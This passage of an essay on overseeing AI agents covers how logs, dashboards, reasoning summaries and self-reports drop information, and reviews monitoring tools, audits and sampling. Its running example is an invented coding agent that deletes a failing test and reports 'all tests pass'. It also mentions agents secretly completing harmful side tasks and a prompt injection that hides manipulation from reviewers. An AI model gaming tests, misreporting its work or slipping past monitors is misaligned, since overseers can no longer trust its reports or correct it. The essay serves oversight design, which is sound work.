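Full records can also be dangerous if they leak. Davies and Bearman note that raw chains of thought sometimes contain hazardous information that the model leaves out of its answer, and that competitors could use them to train their own models. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share design details with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to assessing risk, but it warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. A security log that lists every weakness an agent found would help attackers as well as inspectors.

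These are reasons to send less material to fewer people, but they don't justify keeping less of it. Developers have already used intermediate arrangements. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, participating companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. The public received only METR's report, but METR did not have to rely on the companies' own summaries to write it.

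## Who decides what is left out?

METR's staff wrote their own report on the companies' models, but it is usually harder to tell who left something out. Suppose an agent at the invented firm can't get one test of the payments code to pass. It deletes the test and ends its report with "all tests pass", which is true of the tests that remain. At the end of the quarter, the compliance officer files a form that doesn't mention the deletion, though nobody involved meant to hide it.

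### Where the deleted test could disappear

| Who or what makes the choice | How the deletion could disappear | Where an outsider could find the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who sets up the log | The log shows that a file changed, but not which lines the agent removed | The logging settings |
| Author of the summary prompt or metric | The prompt asks for under 100 words, and the metric covers only the share of tests that pass | The prompt and the dashboard's code |
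| The agent | It mentions four other things | Nowhere directly, only by comparing reports with logs |
| People who designed the agent's training | They rewarded reports that looked successful | The model developer's internal records |
| Vendor of the agent's software | The screen opens on the final message, with the log behind a menu | The product's settings and documentation |
| Lawmaker | The definition of a reportable event doesn't cover deleted tests | The published law |
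| Reader | They see the deletion and don't recognise it as a warning | Nowhere, until somebody tests the reader |

The engineer first decides what the log leaves out. If the log records only that the agent edited a file of payment tests, the deletion looks like any other edit. Storage costs money and logs can expose customers' data, so the engineer may have good reasons for keeping less.

Deleting a failing test can make a metric look better. Before the deletion, 39 of 40 tests passed, a rate of 97.5%. Afterwards, 39 of 39 pass, and the dashboard shows 100%. If the metric's author had chosen to display the number of passing tests and the total, a manager could have seen the total fall from 40 to 39.

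The agent chooses what to mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that in older automated systems a designer decided what the operator's display would show, whereas an agent writes the account of its own work. In the reports they studied, about 63% of the claims described an action, 32% described an outcome, such as a fixed bug, and only 5% described something the agent had not done. Readers most need to check the claims about outcomes, which are the hardest to confirm from a log of actions.

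The agent's reporting habits come partly from its training. If graders rewarded reports that looked successful, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, the people who designed the grading influenced this report without thinking about deleted tests. The vendor of the agent's software decides what developers see first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich criticise products that show the self-report by default, because it reveals less about how the agent worked than any other record does. A lawmaker who requires reports only of actual harm leaves out the deletion until a payment goes wrong.

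The reader of a summary filters it further. In *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (1986), Huber and Richard Daft review decades of research on this and cite the psychologist Donald Campbell, who concluded in 1958 that the most pervasive bias in passing on messages is probably a tendency to make each one match earlier ones. A compliance officer who has read "all tests pass" in sixty reports is likely to read the sixty-first in the same way, even if it mentions a deletion halfway down.

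### Simplifying on purpose

Beer's accountants, who treat three work shifts as one when they calculate costs, show how someone can leave things out responsibly. Suppose each shift costs £6,000 to run. The morning and afternoon shifts each make 300 tonnes, and the night shift makes 150. The accountants divide £18,000 by 750 tonnes and report a cost of £24 a tonne. The true cost is £20 a tonne for the morning and afternoon shifts and £40 a tonne for the night shift.

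The £24 figure is fine for working out the factory's total production cost. But suppose the product sells for £30 a tonne and a manager is considering hiring a second night crew. From the accounts, the manager would expect a profit of £6 a tonne, but a crew that performed like the present night crew would lose £10 a tonne.

Beer accepted this simplification only if it was deliberate and people remembered it. A manager who remembers that the accountants merged the shifts will ask for separate figures before hiring anyone. Remembering is harder, because the people who chose the simplification eventually leave while the figure stays in use. The engineers who set up the firm's dashboard may have known exactly what its twelve figures merged, but someone who joins three years later sees only the figures, with no list of what is missing.

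Before people choose what to leave out of a model, they have already left out everything they never noticed about the system. Beer thought this deeper problem could be disastrous. People may know that their knowledge is incomplete but not know what is missing. For example, the dashboard might omit deletions because its engineers never imagined that an agent would delete a test. Cybersyn's designers missed the distribution of goods for the same reason.

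### Passing on conclusions instead of evidence

Someone can also gain influence over a decision by summarising the evidence for it. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from a body of evidence and passing on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient then has little basis for judging whether the inferences are right, so whoever drew them gains influence, whatever their rank.

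Suppose the firm's agents make five repairs, each with an 80% chance of working, given the evidence. The agents report five bugs as fixed, and the analyst writes "all five faults are now repaired". If the repairs are independent, the chance that this sentence is true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Management sees no sign of doubt and doesn't know that anyone decided to treat 80% as "fixed", though that decision may have affected the release of the software more than anything the managers discussed.

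*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same thing happening between AI agents. An agent may be unsure which of several actions to take, but it passes on only the one it selected. An agent that was nearly certain and one that was almost guessing can therefore send the next agent the same instruction. The paper proposes sending a measure of uncertainty with the instruction, so that the next agent can ask for clarification or check the work. This would help with the five repairs, but somebody would still have to decide how to calculate the measure and how much doubt should stop a release.

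Huber and Daft explain why organisations give summarisers this freedom. People who condense and forward messages have to control their own workload, so they need some discretion over what to shorten, delay or drop. Huber and Daft distinguish summarising, which keeps the meaning, from modifying, which distorts it, but the same discretion allows both. They cite the political economist Anthony Downs, who concluded from interviews with administrators that officials reporting to their superiors exaggerate what reflects well on them and play down what doesn't. Laboratory and field studies support his conclusion. People also soften bad news to spare the recipient distress, even when they have nothing to fear from the reaction.

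These findings are about people. An AI agent isn't seeking promotion, though training on human approval could produce similar habits. Huber and Daft also found very little research on successful summaries, perhaps because distortion is more interesting to write about, so we can't tell from their review how often people summarise accurately.

### Why vague reports can be the best available

Suppose a contractor runs some of the firm's agents. Each finished job needs between 0 and 100 minutes of review, with every length equally likely. The manager wants to spend exactly as long as the job needs, but only the contractor knows how long that is. Reviews delay the contractor's payment, so the contractor always wants the review to be ten minutes shorter than the job needs.

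If the manager believed exact figures, a contractor who knew that a job needed 60 minutes would say 50. The manager would learn to add ten, the contractor would then subtract twenty, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender can say anything without penalty and the recipient can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that when the two sides want somewhat different things, only vague messages can be believable.

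In this case, two messages work. The contractor calls a job "minor" if it needs less than 70 minutes and "serious" if it needs more. The manager spends the average of each range, which is 35 minutes on a minor job and 85 on a serious one. If a job needs exactly 70 minutes, the contractor would like the manager to spend 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers 35 for any shorter job and 85 for any longer one. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

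| How much less review the contractor wants | Most grades the manager can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 2 |
| 25 minutes or more | 1, so the manager learns nothing |

The contractor can write anything in English, yet the two messages carry only about 0.88 bits. A form with a hundred grades would satisfy Beer's third principle but wouldn't help, because the conflict of interest sets the limit, not the number of things the contractor could say. The firm would do better to pay the contractor promptly whatever the length of the review.

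The theory applies most clearly to contractors, vendors and staff, who have interests of their own. Whether a language model has stable interests in this sense is much less certain. The theory also assumes that the manager can't check the message, but an action log often allows some checking.

### Winning approval with an honest test

A reporter can also influence an overseer without being vague or untruthful, by choosing what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full outcome to a judge. Their figures also apply to a report on whether an AI system is ready for deployment.

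Suppose that 30% of the systems a developer submits are sound, and the overseer approves a system only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The developer wants every system approved, so it picks a test that all sound systems and three in seven unsound systems pass, and truthfully reports each result as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". The results for 100 systems are as follows:

| | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Total |
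|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsound | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the systems with a satisfactory report are sound, which is just enough for the overseer to approve them. The overseer approves 60% of all the systems, despite knowing that only 30% are sound and exactly how the test works. The overseer would approve 30% if the test were perfect, and none if there were no test.

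The report is no use to the overseer. Using it, they decide correctly in 70 cases out of 100, approving 30 sound systems and rejecting 40 unsound ones. They would also be right 70 times without the report, because they would reject everything. The report carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether a system is sound, but the developer has arranged the test so that this information changes the overseer's decisions without making them correct more often.

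The developer can let at most three in seven unsound systems pass. If half of the unsound systems passed, only 30 of the 65 satisfactory reports, or 46%, would be about sound systems, and the overseer would reject every system. An overseer who insisted on 75% certainty would force the developer to choose a test that only one in seven unsound systems could pass. The overseer would then approve 40 systems, 30 of them sound, and judge 90 of the 100 systems correctly. This works only if the developer believes that the overseer will keep to the higher standard.

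The overseer in this example is ideally rational, which Little (2023) defines as understanding the speaker's strategy and updating beliefs by the laws of probability. An overseer who took "satisfactory" at face value would be easier to persuade, so the developer could use a test that everything passes.

The result also depends on commitment, meaning that the developer can't distort or conceal its findings once it knows them. Without commitment, the developer would report "satisfactory" every time, and the overseer, expecting this, would approve nothing. Duke University's *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, contrasts commitment with choosing what to disclose after seeing the evidence, and suggests that assuming commitment suits the study of mandatory reporting rules.

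In practice, commitment is often partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a political leader who can sometimes replace a central bank's official report with a message of her choice, without the reader knowing. If the developer's managers replace 20% of test results with "satisfactory", the developer can still win approval for 60% of its systems, but only with a stricter test, which two in seven unsound systems pass. If they replace more than three in seven results, the overseer won't approve anything, even if the test is perfect. A developer can therefore benefit from rules that stop it tampering with its own reports.

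In the agent fleet, the dashboard comes closest to commitment, because the engineers wrote its rules before the day's sessions. An agent writes its self-report after the work is over, and nothing about the report is fixed in advance unless the firm has specified what it must contain. Cheap talk is the closer model for those reports, at least when nobody compares them with the log.

### Reasoning summaries

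Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave customers its full chain of thought, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which also sells access to Claude. The Claude 4 models give customers a summary instead. By mid-2026, Anthropic was telling developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought".

By default, many models leave out even the summary and return an empty field, though customers pay the same either way. *Building with extended thinking*, another Anthropic guide, lists this as the default for Claude Mythos Preview, so developers who want summaries have to ask for them.

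Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the main reason for summarising. Davies and Bearman describe two dangers that are plausible examples: hazardous details in the reasoning, and competitors copying the reasoning to train their own models. According to the guide, a summary also preserves the key ideas and adds very little delay.

A different model writes the summary. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting the documentation in May 2025, noted that the reasoning model doesn't receive the summary. This improves on a self-report in one respect, because the reasoning model doesn't write the account of its own reasoning, but it also means that the reasoning model can't correct mistakes in the summary.

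Customers can't rely on the summarising rule staying the same. AWS's *Extended thinking* warns that the prompt given to the summarising model may change. Suppose the invented firm counts how many summaries mention skipping or deleting a test, and the count falls from 40 one week to 10 the next. The agents may have improved, or a new prompt may have asked for shorter summaries. Anthropic keeps this freedom so that it can improve the product, but the firm then has no guarantee that the two weeks are comparable.

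Anthropic decided that customers would get a summary of the model's reasoning, and the summarising model selects what goes into it. Customers can decide only whether to receive the summary. These decisions also determine what outside researchers see. The short reasoning entries in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, for example, were probably summaries.

### Designers, the model, or nobody?

On one view, human designers still decide what to leave out, since people wrote the prompts, built the dashboard and designed the training. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) supports a version of this. It builds on March and Simon's work on bounded rationality, the idea that people can't attend to all the relevant information or evaluate every alternative. Agents face similar constraints, including a limit on how much text they can take in. The paper concludes that making a group of agents reliable requires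 changing the organisation's structure rather than training each agent separately. A firm with poor summaries would then look at who reports to whom and what each report has to contain.

This view fits the dashboard well, because the same twelve figures leave out the same things every day, but it fits free-text reports less well. When someone tells an agent to summarise its work in four points, they set the length and the agent chooses the contents. If each point covers one of 59 actions, there are 455,126 possible selections, and the prompt's author doesn't know which one the agent will make.

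In any single report, the model decides what is left out. A different model given the same prompt might mention the deleted test. But the firm chose the model and could have required every report to list deleted tests. Like a manager who lets an assistant decide what goes into a briefing, the firm has delegated the choice and can take it back. The model can't be held to account in the way an assistant can, which is a reason to delegate less to it.

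A third view is that the choice of what to leave out is so spread out that nobody makes it. Huber and Daft retell a story about an American army division in Vietnam in 1967. Divisional headquarters ordered soldiers never to burn down hamlets. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong fighters were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any were inside. The company commander told his troops to burn it down. By the time the order reached the troops it had been reversed, though no single officer had turned a prohibition into a command.

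The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered a theory of how this can happen. *The Undecidability of Decision* (Åkerstrøm Andersen, 2001) explains his view that no participant controls a communication, because each reply determines what the earlier message will count as. A choice becomes a decision only when later decisions rely on it as settled, which is why meetings begin by approving the previous meeting's minutes. Choosing which alternatives to consider is also a decision, though people tend to present the alternatives as given. The dashboard's engineers may have meant their categories as a first attempt, but the categories became the firm's official picture of its agents once the analyst started building weekly pages on them.

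This describes the firm well, but it doesn't show that nobody could have chosen differently. Åkerstrøm Andersen accepts that using Luhmann's approach means giving up "why" questions in exchange for its insights. In the army story, the brigade officer who added an exception could have passed on the order unchanged.

The deleted test shows why nobody seems responsible for what is left out. A distinction reaches the regulator only if everyone in the chain keeps it. If the agent had mentioned the deletion, the dashboard would still have dropped it because it had no category for it. If the dashboard had included it, the regulator's form would still have had no question about it. Each person can therefore truthfully say that their own choice made no difference to what the regulator learned.

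Someone with authority over several links doesn't have this excuse. One senior manager at the firm could require deletions to appear in the reports, on the dashboard and in the weekly page. So the first view is closest to the truth within the firm, and if nobody chose an omission, a manager failed to make anyone responsible for it. The third view is more accurate between organisations. The firm can't change how the vendor summarises reasoning, the vendor doesn't write the regulator's form, and the regulator may not know that either choice exists.

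### Does access to the raw record settle the matter?

Access to the logs lets overseers look up what a summary left out, so the firm could reply that they keep the final choice. A manager who hears in June about a test deleted in March can still find out what it checked, provided the engineer chose to log the deleted lines and the firm kept them.

But the manager has to hear about it first. According to Huber and Daft, organisations start to search for information only after somebody recognises a problem and roughly judges that the search is worth the effort. Downs thought that the warning signals had to be very loud and come from several sources. The fleet's dashboard, weekly page and form all derive from the self-reports, so the overseers have fewer independent sources than they seem to. When the agent leaves out the deletion, none of the three shows it, and their agreement may reassure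 a reader who takes them for independent evidence.

Overseers could open logs at random instead of waiting for a warning. One reviewer can check about 44 of the day's 1,000 sessions. If they notice half of the faults they see, they have about a 2% chance of finding this deletion. The right to look therefore gives overseers little control over a rare event unless something directs them to the relevant log. It affects analysts more than the dashboard program, because an analyst who knows that a manager may check the evidence has a reason to be careful, while the program will keep merging the same categories whether or not anyone checks.

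The firm may also store a record that it can't read. According to AWS's guide, the Claude 4 models return their full reasoning in encrypted form alongside the summary. The firm's archive could therefore contain everything the agent wrote while deciding to delete the test, but its managers would still have to rely on the vendor's summary.

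## How can the loss be chosen deliberately and checked?

Overseers who can't read everything can still decide in advance what a summary must keep, then check that the summary kept it. Researchers built several tools in 2026 that could help, though they didn't design all of them for overseers. Each tool is a transducer in Beer's sense, so the same questions apply to all of them.

| Design | What it keeps | What it drops | What it costs | How researchers tested it |
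|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable ledger | Each action with its details | Long file contents and the wording of messages | One full reading of each log | Rules with known answers |
| Risk compression | Signs of danger scattered through a session | Anything a person could read | An extra model, on top of reading the full log | Sessions labelled safe or unsafe |
| Workflow compression | Whatever the agent still needs | Finished business | Tracking which step uses which fact | Whether the agent completed its tasks |
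| Evidence links | The path from a claim to the log | Actions that nothing links to | Building the links for each session | Worked examples, altered programs and real sessions |
| Claim checker | A verdict on each claim | Whatever the report left out | Searching the log for each report | Reports that people had checked |

### Ledgers for questions nobody has asked yet

Suppose the invented firm discovers in October that the payments test was deleted, and bans agents from deleting tests. It wants to know which of the previous quarter's 91,000 sessions would have broken the new rule. The dashboard can't show this because it has no category for deletions. A language model could reread every log, but the firm would have to pay for that again whenever it added a rule.

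Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, propose reading each log once and reusing the result:

1. A "writer" model reads the log and produces a ledger, a short factual record of what the agent did. It doesn't know which rules anyone will check later, and its instructions forbid it to pass judgement.
2. The firm stores the ledger.
3. When a new rule arrives, a "reader" model receives the rule and the ledger, but not the log. It decides whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

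They tested this on 900 recorded sessions of office work and customer service, including 150 in which the agent had secretly completed a harmful side task. One rule forbade emailing anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. Scripts computed the correct answers from the records, so the results didn't depend on another model's output.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a session that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A small model did significantly better with ledgers than with full logs on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no detectable difference on the other four. On rules that combined several facts about the office sessions, the small model scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full logs, while a model more than twice its size scored 0.713.

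This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which sets a limit for an ideal reader, because real models lose track of facts in long texts. When the researchers made the model list the relevant actions in the log before deciding, the ledger's advantage was no longer significant.

Even so, the small model reading the ledger caught only 60% of the violations of those combined rules, with false alarms held to about 10%. From the logs, the larger model caught 45% and the same small model caught 6%.

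How much a ledger saves depends on how many rules the firm checks. In the office sessions, rereading a log takes about 30,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) for each rule. The first check with a ledger takes 34,000, because the writer has to read the log, but each later check takes only about 2,100. The ledger therefore uses fewer tokens in total from the second rule onwards, and checking eight rules with it takes about a fifth of the tokens needed to reread the log for each one. A firm that knows all its rules at the start could check them in a single reading and would save little by writing ledgers.

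Nagarajan and colleagues also compared two kinds of ledger, a form with seven fixed sections and a narrative that described events in order. Across 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative kept that detail with the action 71% of the time, and the form only 30%. In one case, the form reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount that a spending rule depended on. The form had a section for the details of each action, so including a heading doesn't guarantee that the writer will fill it in properly.

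Ledgers scored lower than logs, 0.770 against 0.896, when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. This matters for the invented firm because coding agents' logs are full of files and command outputs. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said, and they sometimes didn't record whether the user or the agent had taken an action.

The researchers therefore advise organisations to keep the raw logs, since every later check will miss a fact that was left out of the ledger. They also say a person should read the raw log before making a decision with serious consequences. They didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer.

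### Compressing for risk

A ledger is meant to be useful for any later question. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a session for one purpose, deciding whether it was unsafe. It targets dangers that no single step reveals, such as an agent that collects customers' addresses early on and sends a file to an outside server an hour later.

TRACE has two parts. A compressor reads the whole session and turns it into 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers. A reader receives the full log and the vectors, and estimates the probability that the session was unsafe. The compressor learns which signs of danger to put into the vectors by training on labelled sessions.

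TRACE was the most accurate method on all three main benchmarks, but its lead varied. With one underlying model, it was right 91.6% of the time on the first benchmark, against 83.1% for a rival that takes written notes as the session unfolds. On another benchmark, TRACE scored 93.4% and the rival 92.6%. In a separate test, TRACE's lead grew with the length of the texts. As they grew to more than 8,000 words, its score fell from 79% to 76%, while the rival's fell from 78% to 55%.

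TRACE gives the reader the vectors alongside the log, because Hong and colleagues expected that judging from the vectors alone would lose important details. The vectors help the reader notice what is already in the log. In Dan Davies's reading of Beer, they work more like a receptor than a translation.

The main weakness is that people can't read the vectors. If TRACE passes the session with the deleted test, a manager can't tell whether the compressor dropped the deletion or the reader classified it as harmless. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make auditing harder when the stakes are high. The firm could still test TRACE by planting similar deletions in copies of old logs and counting how many it flags.

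### What an agent needs to remember

Agents also compress their own histories, because long tasks produce more text than they can usefully keep in context. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called WAAC that decides how much of each fact to keep by working backwards from what the agent still has to do. It can keep the fact exactly, summarise it, replace it with a pointer to the stored original, or drop it from view.

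In one example, an agent using WAAC finds recipes, checks that cookware is available and plays a cooking video. WAAC keeps the exact oven temperatures, summarises the advice in the video, replaces old web pages with pointers and drops redundant search results. On one benchmark, agents using WAAC scored 87.6, against 84.3 for the best rival method, and read about a quarter less text than agents with no compression.

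This is a good way to help an agent finish its work, but it could remove what an overseer most needs. While the payments test is failing, the agent needs the error message. Once the agent has deleted the test, no remaining step depends on that message, so WAAC could drop it, even though the overseer needs it to understand why the deletion matters.

WAAC keeps the originals in storage, so the firm could still recover the message. The danger is that the firm might save money by using the agent's shortened history as its oversight record, or that the agent might write its final report from that history. A better use of the idea would be to work backwards from the overseer's decisions. If a deleted test would make a reviewer reject the work, the record would have to keep the deletion and the error exactly, while file searches could be replaced with pointers to the stored originals.

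### Linking claims to evidence

Pointers can also make a report easier to check. If "all tests pass" links to the log entry for the test run, a reviewer can open that entry and see how many tests ran. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) proposes an AI checking system that rejects any piece of evidence offered without a valid pointer, before considering whether the evidence is true. Because one entry can't show that something never happened, the system confirms an absence by searching all the recorded tool calls.

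*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) draws these links as a graph. A reviewer starts from a claim and follows links marked "supports" or "checked by" back to files, test results and log entries. The system copies the log entries exactly, but a language model groups them and draws most of the links, so Kim and colleagues tell reviewers to treat those groupings and links as interpretation. They demonstrate the system on two examples and don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

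Links from claims don't help with actions that the agent never mentioned. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, start from the actions instead. Fixed rules, without a language model, group the log entries for each request with those for the agent's resulting actions and reply. A monitoring model then looks for decisions that the user should check.

Sun and colleagues tested this partly on 100 real sessions from SWE-chat. The monitor saw each session up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision behind the objection. They scored eight models on three measures each, and organising the evidence improved 22 of the 24 scores. But the best score was only 0.61, so when a monitor finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the agent made no questionable decisions.

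Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check the claims in a report. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the log and has it look for the kinds of false claim that the researchers had found in earlier cases. They compared FaithDetector with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims that people had already checked.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
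|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. The difference of about 13 points shows that even with the full log, a good model performs better when told what to look for.

If one in eight of the invented firm's 4,000 daily claims were false, FaithDetector would raise about 478 alarms, 435 of them correct, and miss 65 false claims. Two people spending two minutes on each alarm could look at them all in a day. These figures depend on the firm's reports resembling those in the study.

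A detector of false claims can't flag what a report leaves out. If firms train agents to avoid being flagged, the agents might learn to leave out real progress, or to word false claims so that the detector misses them. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring over-cautious reports separately from faithful ones. They also recommend that each claim include the conditions of the check and what remains unverified. The agent that tested a plugin with a simulated host program could have reported that result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

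### Does shorter mean less informative?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models trained to write less reasoning before they answer. They tested three small models in 15 settings. To measure monitorability, they planted an influence in the question and checked whether another model, reading only the reasoning, could tell that the influence had changed the answer.

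Monitorability usually fell only slightly when the reasoning was shortened. When the influence was the user's own opinion, the score (1 is best) never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer, the losses were also usually small. But under the tightest length limit they exceeded 0.2 in all three models, with one model's score falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

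The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. One model scored 0.49, while another, which wrote shorter reasoning, scored 0.83.

The heavily shortened reasoning sometimes left out the misleading remark and sometimes mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached by itself. An agent could similarly report "removed one outdated test" and "all tests pass" without revealing that the tests passed only because it had removed that one.

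Faithfulness, measured by how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, fell in 11 of the 15 settings. This was mostly because the models' answers became less consistent, which made them harder to predict from any explanation. In one setting, the reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results count against judging summaries by length, although they did not test agents on complex tasks, and a model that reasons more briefly differs from a summary of an existing log. A firm that limits self-reports to 100 words should measure which facts the reports omit, since a longer report might omit the same ones.

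### How many logs should people read?

The simplest check on any summary is to read complete logs chosen at random. If 1% of sessions contain a hidden fault, the chance that 300 random sessions are all free of one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Reading 300 full logs therefore gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

Seeing a fault is useful only if the reviewer recognises it. Code reviewers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 39% of silent defects. The table shows how many sessions the firm would have to review for a 95% chance of recognising at least one fault, and how long this would take at 10.8 minutes a session.

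| Share of faults reviewers recognise | Sessions to review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 299 | 54 hours |
| Half | 598 | 108 hours |
| 39% | 767 | 138 hours |

Even the largest of these samples is less than 1% of a quarter's sessions, and one person could review it in about three and a half working weeks. Tired reviewers would need to review more sessions, so the firm should spread the work out.

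The same calculation, run in reverse, shows that if 300 random reviews find no faults, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its sessions contain a fault its reviewers would recognise. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a paper on using models in place of laboratory tests, also arrives at about 300 checks for this standard. Small samples prove much less. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), several tasks caused no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of damage still reached 37%.

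The sessions must come from the whole period and every project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends that auditors choose some work because it is important or looks risky, and pick the rest at random so that they can track trends.

The firm can use the same method to test a filter. Suppose a program picks 44 sessions a day for review and passes over 956. Reviewing only the 44 can't show what the program missed, so the firm should also sample from the 956. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, probably fewer than 1% of the passed-over sessions are faulty, but that could still mean nine a day. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) adds that the firm must finalise the filter before looking at the sample. If engineers adjust the program to catch the faults they found, they need a new sample to learn whether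 it has improved.

The stage at which the firm samples also matters. Suppose it gives each job to five agents and uses the work with the most convincing report. Agents that overstate their success may be chosen more often, so faults could be rare across all sessions but common in the work the firm uses. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* makes this point about designs that a model selects as best, and recommends auditing the selected ones.

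### Second summaries and reconstruction tests

Reading a full log takes time, so the firm may also want quicker checks that it can run every day. It could have a second model summarise the log without seeing the agent's report, and send any disagreement to a person. Suppose the agent and the second model each leave out a deletion 60% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both leave it out 36% of the time, but if they always overlook the same deletions, the figure stays at 60% and the second summary doesn't help.

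Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates how often different audits would catch faults that an AI system has already missed. With a second reviewer from the same model family, an audit catches and reports at most 5.9% of any class of fault. An outside audit limited to the provider's logs catches most faults in two classes and none in the other two. These results rest on assumed probabilities rather than measurements, so they illustrate why independence matters but not how much it would help the firm.

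A reconstruction test measures what a reader can recover from a summary. *SUMONE* (2026) uses one to train a model that summarises an agent's history. It hides part of the history and scores the summary by how well another model can fill the gap using the summary and the visible part. An overseer could adapt this by hiding the entries that should affect a decision, such as deletions, rather than random ones. Otherwise, a summary could score well by preserving hundreds of file names.

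The test also has to correct for guessing, because if deletions are rare, a reader who always answers "no deletions" will usually be right. Lewis-Lim and colleagues deal with a similar problem by measuring the improvement over guessing. If the firm builds a test set in which half of the sessions contain deletions, a reader who is right 50% of the time without the summaries and 80% with them has gained 30 of the 50 available percentage points, or 60% of the possible improvement.

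### Publishing what is left out

Beer accepted the accountants' merging of three shifts as long as people remembered it. A published list of omissions would help them to remember. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a claim about an agent should name the policy it refers to, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. If the necessary evidence is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", so a gap can't pass as good news. For the invented firm's dashboard, part of the list might look like this:

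| Not on the dashboard | Record that would show it | Who or what writes that record |
|---|---|---|
| Which sessions failed | Action logs | The surrounding software |
| Tests that agents deleted | Action logs, if they include the deleted lines | The surrounding software |
| Why an agent chose a repair | Self-reports, in part | The agent |
| Work by agents on employees' private accounts | None | Nobody |

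Software can add to the list automatically. The system that Kim and colleagues built records any part of a transcript it doesn't recognise instead of skipping it. But people can list only the omissions they know about. Random reviews can reveal others, and when a reviewer finds something important that the dashboard couldn't have shown, the firm can add it to the dashboard or to the list.

### Dividing the filtering between layers

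*The CASE Framework* divides the filtering among several layers. Software handles routine problems, an AI system investigates those the software can't resolve, and people decide the remaining cases. The person receives a packet with the agent's intended task, a score for how far the agent departed from that task, a proposed remedy and links to the full record. The framework also calls for measuring the oversight itself, for example by testing the quality of approvals.

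The links are the best part of this design, because they let a person check the material behind the packet. The design's weakness is that each layer filters what the next one receives. Suppose ten of a day's sessions are faulty and each of the two automatic layers passes on 90% of the faulty sessions it receives. About eight reach a person, who never learns of the other two. To find such misses, the firm would have to randomly sample the sessions each layer closed, as well as those it passed up.

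The packet can also mislead. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a procurement agent reads a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and the resulting packets hide the manipulation from reviewers. Summarising multiplies human capacity, as the framework claims, only if the summary keeps what the person needs for the decision.

### Does an AI checker need a checker?

Every model that writes a ledger, flags a session or checks a claim is another transducer with its own blind spots. Simple rules have blind spots too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined automatic detectors of agents' behaviour and found that one rule could not represent between 10% and 85% of the fault events it should have covered. A second checker to watch the first would only extend the chain of transducers. The firm can end the chain by having people read raw logs chosen at random,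 so that no model's judgement affects which logs they see, and by planting known faults. This limits how long a checker's blind spot can go unnoticed, provided the logs record the fault and the reviewers can recognise it.
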